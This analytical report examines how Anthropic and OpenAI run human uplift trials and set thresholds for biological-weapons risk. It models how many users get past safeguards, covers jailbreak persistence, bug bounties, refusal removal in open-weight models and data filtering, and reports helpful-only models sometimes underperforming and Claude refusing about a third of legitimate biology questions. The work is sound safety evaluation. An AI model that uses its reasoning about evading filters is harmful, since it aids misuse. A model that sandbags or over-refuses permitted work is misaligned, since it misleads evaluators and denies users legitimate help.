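Anthropic had other evidence for treating the two models differently. On a long automated virology task, Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of Level 3 ability, while Sonnet 4 scored 0.55. Deloitte's experts thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but found Sonnet 4 similar to its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7. However, on 33 questions about biological weapons, both new models beat the experts on 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7.

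Sonnet 3.7 went through the same planning trial in an earlier round, and its uplift was 1.53 times under Deloitte's updated rubric. Scoring both rounds with the same rubric removes one difference between them, but the participants were still different.

### A limit that no model could reach

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) noted that the level Anthropic associated with significant additional risk, five times the control group's 25%, was 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could have reached that level. Anthropic did not publish the rubric or say what range the scores could take.

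The alternative criterion has the same problem, because adding a raw gain of 0.8 to the control group's 25% would give 105%. With that control score, the highest possible ratio was 4. Because scores can't exceed 100%, neither criterion can be met if the control group scores above 20%. A control group that does well without AI can therefore put a ratio limit out of reach without making the model any safer.

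This did not affect the decision about Opus 4, which depended on the lower limit. Reaching that limit of 2.8 times would have required a score of 70%, seven percentage points more than the Opus 4 group achieved. But Anthropic would never have acted if it had waited for a result at the upper limit.

Anthropic says it withholds details because some of its biological thresholds and results are sensitive, and that it gives the complete assessment to its outside testing partners. Ho and Berg partly accept this argument, but reply that companies also leave out details that seem harmless and matter a great deal, such as the range of possible scores. They add that developers have an incentive to test weakly or report too little, because a worrying result creates extra work. They still found Anthropic's reporting the most comprehensive of the eight companies they examined, with ten biological evaluations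 for Opus 4 compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

Ho and Berg don't think the existing tests are strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Sceptics regard laboratory skill and access to equipment as the main obstacles, and written plans test neither. But the tests do make the risk plausible, so Ho and Berg conclude that Anthropic was largely justified in adding the protections.

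### After the decision, a different question

Anthropic did not repeat the trial for its next model, Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025. According to the model's *System Card Addendum* (2025), the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its capability thresholds, required full testing only for a model "notably more capable" than the last one tested in full. A model met that standard if it had at least four times as much effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods), or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and in ways of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated. Opus 4.1 met neither condition. Anthropic ran automated tests voluntarily and kept the Level 3 protections.

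The November evaluations for Opus 4.5 also did not include the planning trial. Anthropic had already added the protections that the trial was meant to inform, so repeating it could only have justified removing them. Anthropic now needed to determine whether a model required Level 4 protections. The relevant threshold, CBRN-4, concerned substantial help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources.

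Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a trial with a harder task and more qualified participants, in which people with doctoral-level expertise wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Deloitte designed the trial and the rubric, which lists 18 possible critical failures. Before the trial, Anthropic registered two results that it would treat as an important sign of growing capability: a mean score more than twice the control group's, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures.

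| Model | Mean score | Critical failures | Uplift over its own control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 9.57 | 1.32 times |
| Opus 4 | 0.498 | 8.36 | 1.82 times |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 5.8 | 1.97 times |

Opus 4.5 just missed the first criterion and missed the second by 1.3 failures. Its participants had four days, while the Opus 4 participants had two, which makes the two results harder to compare. The control group also improved. Dividing each mean score by its uplift ratio implies that the control score rose from about 0.27 in the Opus 4 trial to about 0.34 in the Opus 4.5 trial.

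For this reason, Anthropic calculated each trial's ratio from that trial's own control group. If it had compared Opus 4.5 users with the Opus 4 trial's controls, the uplift would have been about 2.4 times and crossed the limit, partly because the Opus 4.5 users had more time.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 had not crossed CBRN-4 and released it with Level 3 protections. It admitted the conclusion was less clear than it would have liked, partly because it had a limited understanding of what a state weapons programme needs. Much of that information is restricted.

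### 5.6, 6.6 and 4.3

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, reports an apparent step backwards from Opus 4.5. Participants using Opus 4.6 averaged a score of 0.52 and 6.6 critical failures, compared with 5.6 failures for Opus 4.5. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported an average of 4.3 failures for people using that model, and gave the same figure for Opus 4.5 as the earlier card.

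Anthropic revised its figures for Opus 4.5 from 5.8 failures and a score of 0.668 in November to 5.6 failures and a score of 0.61 in February. The figures for Opus 4 stayed the same apart from rounding. Anthropic does not explain the revision where it gives the new figures, and the failure count improved while the score got worse. If the control group's score did not also change, the revised score implies an uplift of about 1.8 times, the same as for Opus 4, and the small improvement reported in November disappears.

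The rise in average critical failures from 5.6 with Opus 4.5 to 6.6 with Opus 4.6 is well within what chance could produce. Ten people used each model. The best Opus 4.6 protocol had only two critical failures, 4.6 below the group's average, and in a group of ten a gap that wide requires a standard deviation of at least about 1.6. Even if all ten protocols in the Opus 4.5 group had the same number of critical failures, which is unrealistic, the 95% interval for the difference between the models would extend about 1.2 failures either side of 1.0, and so include zero. Any variation in the Opus 4.5 group would make the interval wider.

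The conditions also differed. Participants had four days with Opus 4.5 but three with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. This may matter less than it seems, because Anthropic says everyone in these three groups could spend 16 hours on the task. Still, the extra day gave people more time between sessions, and perhaps a better chance to notice mistakes. The biologists were also different, and a group of ten can easily include, by chance, two or three who know the subject unusually well.

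Opus 4.6 may really be less capable than Opus 4.5, but the difference is unlikely to be large. It scored slightly lower on two long virology tasks (0.79 against 0.845 and 0.90 against 0.912). It did slightly better on virology questions with images and much better on computational biology, where it passed the lower limit on all six tasks, compared with three for Opus 4.5. In a separate uplift trial on new biological workflows, people did about equally well with either model.

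Anthropic might also have changed something that made Opus 4.6 less helpful. Refusals are an unlikely explanation because participants used a version without safeguards, and nothing in the company's account of the trial suggests that it deliberately made the model worse at virology. But human trials take so long that Anthropic ran them on early snapshots, which it compared with the released models using automated tests. In November it said that the snapshot "performed equivalently", and in 2026 it said only that the snapshots had comparable capabilities relevant to risk. An early snapshot could be worse at this task in a way that the automated tests miss.

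The fall from 6.6 to 4.3 is more likely to reflect a better model. It is more than twice as large as the earlier rise, the time limits were the same, and Mythos Preview scored higher than Opus 4.6 on the virology questions and on both long tasks. With 10 people in one group and 12 in the other, a difference of 2.3 would be statistically significant if the standard deviation were below about 2.6 in both groups. Anthropic claims significance only for the comparison between Mythos Preview and the internet-only control group, which had six people. The Opus 4.6 average is identical in the two system cards, so it probably comes from the same ten participants. If so, the two groups worked at different times, and randomization did not make them comparable.

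The published averages can't separate the effect of the model from the effects of the participants, the snapshot and chance. The individual scores would show how much of the difference chance could explain. To isolate the model's effect, Anthropic would have had to randomly assign biologists to Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 in the same trial. As a forecast, the Opus 4.5 result would have overstated the help people got from Opus 4.6, and the Opus 4.6 result would have understated the help from Mythos Preview.

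Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task alone, with extra tools. Its five attempts averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the biologists who used it. Those biologists apparently added little to what the model could do alone. If so, testing a model by itself may become a reasonable and far cheaper way to estimate what such a group can produce on paper with its help.

### The limit moved before the result arrived

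When Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 result, it also tightened the criterion for concern. An important signal would now require an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures (10% of the possible total), instead of fewer than 4.5 (25%). The new version does not include the other original criterion, a doubling of the control group's score.

Opus 4.6, with 6.6 failures, missed both the old and new limits, so the change made no difference to its result. Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have met the old limit but was far from meeting the new one.

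Anthropic does not seem to have changed the limit to excuse this result. It published the change in early February, before the first version of Mythos Preview became available inside the company on 24 February. In November, it had already called the limits highly conservative and warned that it might revise them. It argued that a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol, so people who average four critical failures still don't have a working protocol.

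A rough calculation supports this. Suppose each of the 18 possible failures is equally likely and independent of the others. Then about 0.6% of protocols would have no critical failures at an average of 4.5, and about 15% would have none at an average of 1.8. Real errors cluster because skilled people make fewer of every kind, so flawless protocols would probably be more common than this at either average.

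The new limit is a poor early warning if, as these numbers suggest, about one participant in seven can write a flawless protocol by the time the signal appears. The old limit was better suited to that purpose, and Anthropic could have kept both. Neither limit marks the point at which someone could make the virus, because even a perfect protocol would leave a lot of difficult laboratory work, as Anthropic points out.

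### A new policy changes what the answer is for

Anthropic adopted the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and Mythos Preview was the first model with a system card under it. Earlier versions required the company to decide whether each model needed a particular safety level's protections. Most of its tests were "rule-out" tests, in which a low result let Anthropic conclude that a model lacked a dangerous ability, while a high result meant only that the test could no longer rule that ability out.

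Under the new policy, Anthropic still has to say whether a model has crossed certain thresholds, but it gives more weight to the total risk after safeguards. It publishes its assessment of that risk in regular Risk Reports, and uses the system card for a much more capable model to explain how the model changes the assessment. A trial result is therefore one input to a broader judgement, and determines the level of protection less directly than before.

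The thresholds for biological weapons changed too:

| Threshold | Who gets significant or substantial help | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 (old) | People with basic technical training | Making or obtaining and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| CB-1 (new) | People with basic technical training | Chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
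| CBRN-4 (old) | State programmes with moderate resources | Designing new weapons, greatly speeding up existing work or greatly lowering technical barriers |
| CB-2 (new) | Threat actors such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | Chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |

CB-1 is close to the old Level 3 threshold, but CB-2 differs more from CBRN-4. CB-2 covers groups other than states but requires a much worse outcome, and Anthropic describes it as a threshold for novel weapons. A model that greatly sped up a state's work on a known weapon could have crossed CBRN-4 without crossing CB-2.

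In February Anthropic listed the virus-protocol trial among its tests for Level 4, but in April it listed the trial under known biological weapons, the subject of CB-1. The company says it is hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview crosses CB-1, but it applied the corresponding safeguards anyway. Anthropic's best result so far on this task therefore came when the result had little bearing on which safeguards it would apply.

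Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, but not because of this trial. It attributes the decision largely to the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws in software, and says that the scaling policy did not require the restriction.

### Trials about new weapons

Anthropic used two other trials to study whether a model could help experts go beyond published science. The first, reported with Opus 4.6, involved 20 molecular biologists with doctorates. Some had Claude and the others had only the internet, and both groups had up to 20 hours over three days to write detailed reports on new biological workflows. Several experts graded the reports independently.

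People with Claude scored about twice as high as those without it. Anthropic had decided in advance to require both a significant difference and at least some participants succeeding fully. No plan was widely judged highly creative or likely to work, so the results did not meet the second condition. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 did not need Level 4 protections, but warned that the margin for such conclusions was narrowing.

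Anthropic reported a different trial for Mythos Preview, in which ten biologists with doctoral training but no weapons expertise had up to 16 hours to develop a scenario for a biological catastrophe. All ten used the model, and Anthropic describes no control group. Outside experts assessed how much the model had helped with each plan and whether the plan could succeed. No plan did well on both measures, and the experts considered the results similar to those for earlier models.

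The second study is not an uplift trial by the definition used here, because it had no control group. Graders had to guess what the same biologist would have written without Claude. They can recognise a bad plan, so the study is useful evidence that the model did not make these ten people dangerous. It is much weaker evidence of the size of the improvement, and its result cannot be compared with the doubling in the earlier study.

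The table brings the human trials together. A dash means that the system cards discussed here give no figure.

| Trial and model | People with Claude / without | Time allowed | Result | What it can be compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, Sonnet 3.7 | – | – | 1.53 times control | Loosely with Sonnet 4 and Opus 4; same rubric, earlier round |
| Planning, Sonnet 4 | 8–10 / 8–10 | Up to 2 days | 42% against 25%; 1.70 times | Opus 4; the snapshot was probably weaker than the final model |
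| Planning, Opus 4 | 8–10 / 8–10 | Up to 2 days | 63% against 25%; 2.53 times | Sonnet 4 |
| Virus protocol, Sonnet 3.7 | – | – | 9.6 failures; 1.32 times | Ratio only |
| Virus protocol, Opus 4 | – | 2 days | 8.4 failures; 1.82 times | Ratio only |
| Virus protocol, Opus 4.5 | 10 / 11 | 4 days | 5.6 failures (first reported as 5.8); 1.97 times before the revision | Ratio only, with caution |
| Virus protocol, Opus 4.6 | 10 / 6 | 3 days | 6.6 failures | Mythos Preview |
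| Virus protocol, Mythos Preview | 12 / 6 | 3 days | 4.3 failures | Opus 4.6 |
| New workflows, Opus 4.6 | 20 in total | 20 hours over 3 days | About 2 times control | Opus 4.5 on the same task |
| Catastrophe scenarios, Mythos Preview | 10 / none | Up to 16 hours | No plan both greatly helped and likely to work | None |

The planning ratios and the virus-protocol ratios are not directly comparable. Opus 4 has an uplift of 2.53 times in one trial and 1.82 times in the other. The trials used different tasks, participants and rubrics, while the model hardly changed.

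### How much now depends on judgement

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed CB-2, but this depends on how one reads the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that on a very literal reading, this model and many others already give threat actors "significant help", because they make people more productive in general. The company instead takes the threshold to mean a major change in what such people can do, like having constant access to a world-leading expert. It said it would probably rewrite the policy to match. That interpretation is reasonable, but no one can tell from a trial whether a doubling of scores counts as "significant help" until someone defines the term.

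The main evidence came from more than a dozen experts, who rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model gave specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, and none gave it a 4, meaning rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Anthropic would have treated the result as a sign of CB-2 ability if at least a third of the panel, and at least three people, had chosen 4.

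The experts' reasons are more informative than their ratings. They found Mythos Preview very good at combining published research from several fields, but it tended to propose complicated designs where simple ones would do. It also presented speculation as confidently as established steps, and tended to elaborate on a bad idea instead of challenging it. Graders in the scenario trial independently noticed this last tendency, which makes the finding more credible.

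A dozen opinions are still a small sample, and only two experts examined chemical weapons. One expert who is unusually strict or has a poor session with the model can shift the outcome. Anthropic concedes that its judgements rely increasingly on subjective assessments, because the models now score too high on many of its automated tests for the results to rule anything out.

The automated evidence that remains may also underestimate the models. In one test, Mythos Preview analysed data on genetic sequences and designed new ones, and on average it did better than three-quarters of the 57 human specialists who did the same task. The specialists had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a limit of a million tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. Models often do better on hard problems with a higher token limit, and Anthropic could check whether this applies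 here by publishing scores at several limits.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, one model released with two sets of safeguards, places the model closer to the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 abilities and again judges that it does not cross CB-2, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also believes that without safeguards the model can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, which nearly meets the first half of the CB-2 definition. The model stays below the threshold because of the second half, which concerns weapons capable of far worse than past catastrophes, and because of how Anthropic interprets "significantly".

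Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again relying heavily on a small number of experts. That conclusion is probably right, based on the public evidence. But Anthropic has disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it gave outside groups a near-final version to examine for other dangers, such as autonomous behaviour. Outside experts with access to the unpublished results could check whether those results support the conclusion, even without running another trial.

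## Does a trial of the unprotected model describe the protected one?

In most of Anthropic's trials, participants used versions of Claude that hardly anyone outside the company can use. Developers have good reasons to test the unprotected, or "helpful-only", model, although a trial of the released system would measure the help people actually get.

Refusals hide what a model can do. If a participant asks for help and the model refuses, the trial records little uplift, whether or not the model could have answered. Anthropic found that refusals could lower Mythos 5.1's scores in red-teaming, uplift trials and some automated tests, so it took several of those scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot.

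A trial of the unprotected model also stays relevant for longer. Developers often add, tighten or remove the filters around a model. Each change can put a trial of the protected system out of date, but it doesn't affect an estimate made without the filters. If the developer retrains the model itself or removes knowledge from it, however, the old estimate describes an earlier version of the model.

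Developers treat the unprotected model's result as an upper limit. Safeguards can only reduce the help a model gives, so if people gain 30 points from the unprotected model, they should gain at most 30 from the protected one. A developer that considers 30 points tolerable could release the model without knowing how well its filters work.

### How an upper limit can be too low

A trial measures how much a model helped its participants, and the model may help other people more. A trial of the unprotected version therefore gives a reliable upper limit on the released version's uplift only for users who are no more skilled than the participants and have no better tools. The unprotected version must also be as capable as the released one.

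A user's skill makes a large difference to how much the model helps. In a chemical weapons trial of Mythos 5, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports that the model provided more capability to people with more expertise and to those who put more effort into drawing out its abilities, and that performance fell rapidly when users steered it badly. Anthropic sensibly takes this as a reason to expect less of the model in ordinary use than in its tests, but the same finding means that a trial with unpractised participants can underestimate what a skilled user would gain. If practised users gained 45 points from the unprotected model, a filter that removed a quarter of that gain would still leave them with about 34 points, above the supposed limit of 30.

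Anthropic partly addressed this in its biological trial of Mythos 5 by giving each of the five teams a biologist with a doctorate, an expert in operations and an experienced user of language models.

Better tools can raise uplift even if the model stays the same. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 two versions of the genetic-sequence test described earlier. The second raised the time limit from two hours to 24 and the token limit from one million to two million, and it included eight graded reports from an older model's attempts. Mythos 5 did better on the second version by every measure except overall prediction accuracy. The time, token limit and background material all changed together, so it's unclear which of them helped. Anthropic also expects better software and prompting to reduce some of the faults its testers found, such as invented citations. Better tools alone may therefore make an upper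 limit measured in June too low by December.

The unprotected version may also be less capable than the released one, because removing refusals can affect other behaviour. Testers found that Mythos 5.1 made overoptimistic plans and presented guesses as established figures. Anthropic says these faults are not unique to helpful-only models but may be more pronounced in the variant its testers used. The helpful-only versions of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 also occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks that were harmful or dual-use (usable for either research or harm).

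Anthropic thinks this did not significantly affect its conclusions. That may be right, but Anthropic assumed that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 and the final model had broadly similar relevant abilities, and did not compare them directly. It could easily do so by running both versions on tasks that neither refuses, such as the genetic-sequence test, which refusals did not affect.

Each of these problems makes the estimate too low, which is dangerous in an estimate meant as an upper limit. A high result from an unprotected trial is therefore more informative than a low one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes a similar warning from David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

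### A formula for deployed uplift

Even an accurate upper limit doesn't reveal how much help people get from the released system. That also depends on how many of them get past the safeguards:

deployed uplift = p × unprotected uplift + (1 − p) × protected uplift

Here p is the share of users the safeguards do not stop. Protected uplift is what the other users gain from the answers the system still gives them.

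Suppose uplift is 30 points without safeguards and 5 points when the safeguards work. If p, the share of users the safeguards fail to stop, is 0.2, deployed uplift is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 points. If p is 0.6, deployed uplift is 20 points, but a trial of the unprotected model would give the same result in both cases.

When safeguards work well, a precise estimate of unprotected uplift matters less than a good estimate of p. If p is 0.2, an error of 10 points in the unprotected figure changes the estimate of deployed uplift by only 2 points. If unprotected uplift is 25 points, mistaking a p of 0.6 for 0.2 changes that estimate by 10 points.

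The formula assumes that people who get past the safeguards would gain as much from the unprotected model as everyone else. They may gain more, because the skill that gets them past a filter also helps them use the model. If they gain 45 points instead of 30, deployed uplift at p = 0.2 is 13 points. If they are experts who need little help and gain only 10 points, it is 6 points. So p should be multiplied by the unprotected uplift among the people who get through, rather than the average over all participants.

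### Why ordinary volunteers cannot supply p

Whether safeguards stop someone depends partly on how hard that person tries. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of attempts to get a dangerous answer, attempts are independent, and one success gives the full unprotected uplift. The chance of getting through at least once in n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The table uses the same uplifts as before, 30 and 5 points.

| Attempts before giving up | p | Deployed uplift |
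|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 7.5 points |
| 5 | 0.41 | 15.2 points |
| 10 | 0.65 | 21.3 points |
| 20 | 0.88 | 27.0 points |

Real attempts are not independent, and a long project may need many dangerous answers instead of one. Developers can also penalize repeated attempts. If each blocked attempt carries a 30% chance of permanently losing access, someone who keeps trying until they succeed or lose access gets through only about 27% of the time. Account checks and monitoring can therefore matter as much as the filter's accuracy.

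Volunteers in a trial have little reason to persist, because they want to finish the task and collect their payment. Many will move on after the first refusal. If 5 of 100 volunteers get past the safeguards, the trial gives a reasonable estimate of p for similar volunteers. Recruiting 10,000 volunteers would make that estimate more precise but no more relevant to someone prepared to spend months trying.

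A developer can pay skilled testers to attack the safeguards, but this mainly shows whether a weakness exists and how long it takes to find, not what share of malicious users would find it. Anthropic reports that an outside bug bounty for Fable 5 found no universal jailbreak, a method that works against a wide range of blocked requests, in over 1,000 hours of testing. If all those hours were equally productive, the average discovery rate is, with 95% confidence, at most about three per 1,000 hours. At that upper limit, a team with another 1,000 hours would have a 95% chance of finding one. The bounty is therefore good evidence that the safeguards would stop casual misuse, but weak evidence that they would stop a well-funded group.

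Anthropic says that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can catch them before people use them at scale. In terms of the formula, it is trying to keep p low for people with limited time and money.

Someone who finds a way around the safeguards can also share it, which can change p for many people at once. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that access to Fable 5 was restricted after Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards. Access was later restored. An average deployed uplift of 10 points could therefore mean that a fifth of users always get through, or that all users get through a fifth of the time.

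Some attackers could avoid the filters by stealing the model, and p is 1 for any who succeed. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state actor that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, but it does not think such actors are prioritising this.

Estimating p separately for different kinds of user makes more sense than looking for one value. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes describing a potential attacker by technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A developer could report, for instance, that p is probably below 0.05 for a novice working alone for a weekend and unknown for a funded team working for a year.

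### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Astra

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is for the general public. When its classifiers detect a request in a restricted area, such as cybersecurity or biology, the Claude apps pass the request to a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend important software. It also planned a programme that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards, but not the cyber ones, for selected biology researchers.

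| Form of access | Cyber requests | Biology requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 in June 2026 | Less capable model answers restricted requests | Less capable model answers almost all |
| Fable 5 from 7 August 2026 | Less capable model answers restricted requests | Less capable model answers dual-use research requests; Fable answers most everyday ones |
| Mythos 5 for software defenders | Cyber safeguards lifted | Safeguards remain |
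| Planned access for biologists | Safeguards remain | Biology and chemistry safeguards lifted |
| Helpful-only version for trials | No safeguards | No safeguards |

A single biology trial of the unprotected model gives an upper limit for every row, subject to the problems above, but deployed uplift differs from row to row. Anthropic uses the name "Mythos 5" for versions with different safeguards lifted, so readers can't tell from the name which figure applies.

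Because blocked requests go to a less capable model, protected uplift is not zero. For someone who never gets past the classifiers, it is roughly the help that model gives on blocked requests plus the help Fable gives on the rest. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi argues that Anthropic would not have given the public Mythos without the classifiers, so the realistic alternative to getting Opus for some requests was getting it for all of them. By the same reasoning, Fable's release adds little to the uplift of people whose dangerous requests all go to Opus, since they could already use Opus.

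Protected uplift can also change without any change to Fable. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), blocked biology requests now go to Claude Opus 5. If Opus 5 is more helpful with these requests than Opus 4.8 was, everyone the classifiers stop gets more help. For example, if protected uplift rose from 5 to 9 points, deployed uplift at p = 0.2 would rise from 10 to 13.2 points.

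The same update made the classifiers narrower. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. It then rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests passed to the less capable Opus 5 by about 85% in its tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but gives no figure for how often it fails to. The update could have left p unchanged if it removed only false alarms, or raised it if some dangerous requests now get through. A trial of the protected system from June can't show which happened, but the unprotected estimate is as valid as it was before the update.

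Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable sessions involved a switch to Opus 4.8, but this figure is not evidence about p. Suppose 100 sessions in a million are dangerous. The classifiers could trigger in 50,000 sessions and catch all 100 of the dangerous ones or none of them.

Anthropic's cyber tests of Fable 5 are informative about protected uplift, but not about p. Fable made no progress on the tasks when the classifiers were set to block requests outright. But the tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards, so the result applies only when nobody tries to evade them.

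OpenAI also gives users different levels of access to one model, GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026 it classified Astra as its first model to reach the critical level for cybersecurity in its safety policy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and the company plans to offer less restrictive safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. For those testers p is 1 by design, while for the public it depends on how well the refusals hold up.

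These programmes tend to grow. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* announces that security teams can apply for advanced cyber abilities on several other Claude models. Each expansion gives more people access to something close to the unprotected model, even if no safeguard fails. Most of them will have good intentions, so the effect on harmful use depends on how well the company vets applicants and whether those it approves keep their accounts secure.

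### Whose refusal was it?

Products often have more than one layer of safeguards. A company that builds a biology assistant on another developer's model may add its own filter. If the assistant then refuses dangerous questions, the filter may get credit for refusals that came from the underlying model. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, separates the two sources of refusals.

In Mahato's setup, each question goes first to the provider's model. If the model refuses, the question goes no further. If it answers, an added controller can allow the answer, attach a warning, remove part of it or refuse. Let P be 1 if the provider refuses and 0 otherwise, and let D be 1 if the controller intervenes on an answer that reaches it. Whether anything intervenes, I, is then

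I = P + (1 − P)D

Mahato calculates selectivity, which is how often the system intervenes on dual-use questions minus how often it intervenes on matched benign ones. A system that refuses everything or nothing has a selectivity of zero. Because the two terms in the formula are additive, the contributions of the provider and the controller are too.

The main experiment paired each of two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with three controllers and used 47 matched sets of questions. To pass, a combination had to have positive selectivity and intervene on at most 20% of ordinary research questions, after allowing for statistical uncertainty in both. Two of the six combinations passed, and both used Opus.

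The two controllers' success came entirely from Opus's own refusals. Opus refused all 47 dual-use questions and 21 of the 47 benign ones, which gives a selectivity of 55.3 points before any controller acts. One controller added 0.0 points, and the other lowered selectivity by 4.3 points because it intervened on two more benign questions.

This doesn't show that the controllers were useless. Opus refused every dual-use question, so they had nothing dangerous to catch. The controllers might stop many of the people who get past Opus's refusals, or none. Someone estimating p would need to test the controllers on the answers those people receive.

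The study also shows that safeguards can block legitimate users. On a set of legitimate biology questions, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. A company that builds on either Claude model can't lower that rate by adjusting its own filter, because when the model refuses, there is no answer for the filter to let through.

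Such rates depend heavily on the questions. Opus 4.5 refused none of the ordinary research questions in the main experiment's test set, but 45% of the benign questions in the matched sets. In a later test with 104 new pairs, it refused 30% of the benign questions and 88% of those it was supposed to refuse. The 12% it failed to refuse is a share of questions, each asked once, so it is not an estimate of p. Both combinations that had passed the main experiment failed this test because they blocked too many benign questions.

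Despite its title, the study has no human participants. "Uplift" here means a change in benchmark results compared with a reference form of access, and Mahato states that the study measures neither human capability nor a reduction in biological risk. The study also does not establish how much dangerous content remains in an answer after a controller adds a warning or removes text. Mahato tested automated graders for that purpose, but they judged the direction of a change correctly in only 36% to 59% of cases, below the required 90%.

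The separation is still useful when a provider changes its safeguards. If most of a product's protection comes from the provider's refusals, the product's deployed uplift can rise when the provider loosens its classifier, even if the company selling the product changes nothing. Mahato therefore warns against treating the effect of Opus's refusals as stable until someone repeats the test under later versions of the provider's policy.

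### When anyone can remove the safeguards

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* points out that users can disable the filters around such a model and train away its refusals, and that the developer can't monitor these users or withdraw their copies. People without the skill to do this can download a version that someone else has altered. For a determined user, p is therefore close to 1, and deployed uplift in the earlier example is close to 30 points.

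For a closed model, the uplift estimated without safeguards is a worst case that most users will never reach. But anyone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so the estimate is close to the uplift they would get, and a trial that keeps the refusals in place would be seriously misleading.

An upper limit that is too low also does more damage for an open-weight model. If users turn out to gain more than the trial suggested, the developer can't tighten the filters or suspend access, as it could with a closed model. Users can keep improving their skills and tools for as long as copies exist. They can also train the model further on the harmful task, which may add abilities that the helpful-only version lacked. To get a credible upper limit, the developer would have to do that training itself before the trial.

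OpenAI examined these risks before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI concluded that releasing it could add new biological risks. The test was a question benchmark, so it does not measure how much the model would help a person.

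The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated that open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones by six months to a year. If the same lag applies to dangerous abilities, an uplift estimate for an unprotected closed model is also an early indication of how much uplift downloadable models will give within about a year, whatever safeguards the closed model has.

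## What if the developer changes what the model knows, or trains it toward the test?

If a developer keeps dangerous knowledge out of its next model, or uses training to remove that knowledge from the current one, an uplift estimate for the old unprotected version is probably too high for the new version, even for people who get past every safeguard. The cheapest check is to run a question benchmark on the new version, and a low score may then replace a new trial.

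That substitution is risky because the evidence on these methods comes almost entirely from benchmarks and similar automated tests. None of the four main studies of removing knowledge gave people an altered model and compared them with a control group. Amazon's retest of its radiological result comes closest, but Amazon changed the model and its filters together. The studies can show that a model has lost knowledge, but readers have to infer how that loss affects uplift.

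### Leaving the material out

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the text of an enormous collection of documents. Data filtering removes dangerous documents from the collection beforehand. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with sensitive biology:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on sensitive topics. After a second check, 6,178 terms remained.
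2. Software searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two and stayed in the collection.
3. The researchers either discarded all the flagged documents or passed them to a classifier, which discarded some and let the rest back in.
4. They trained new models from scratch on what was left.

The strict filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main collection and 9% of a smaller one used at the end of training. The looser filter treated the main collection the same way but used the classifier on the smaller one, discarding about 5% of it. All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on the same amount of text.

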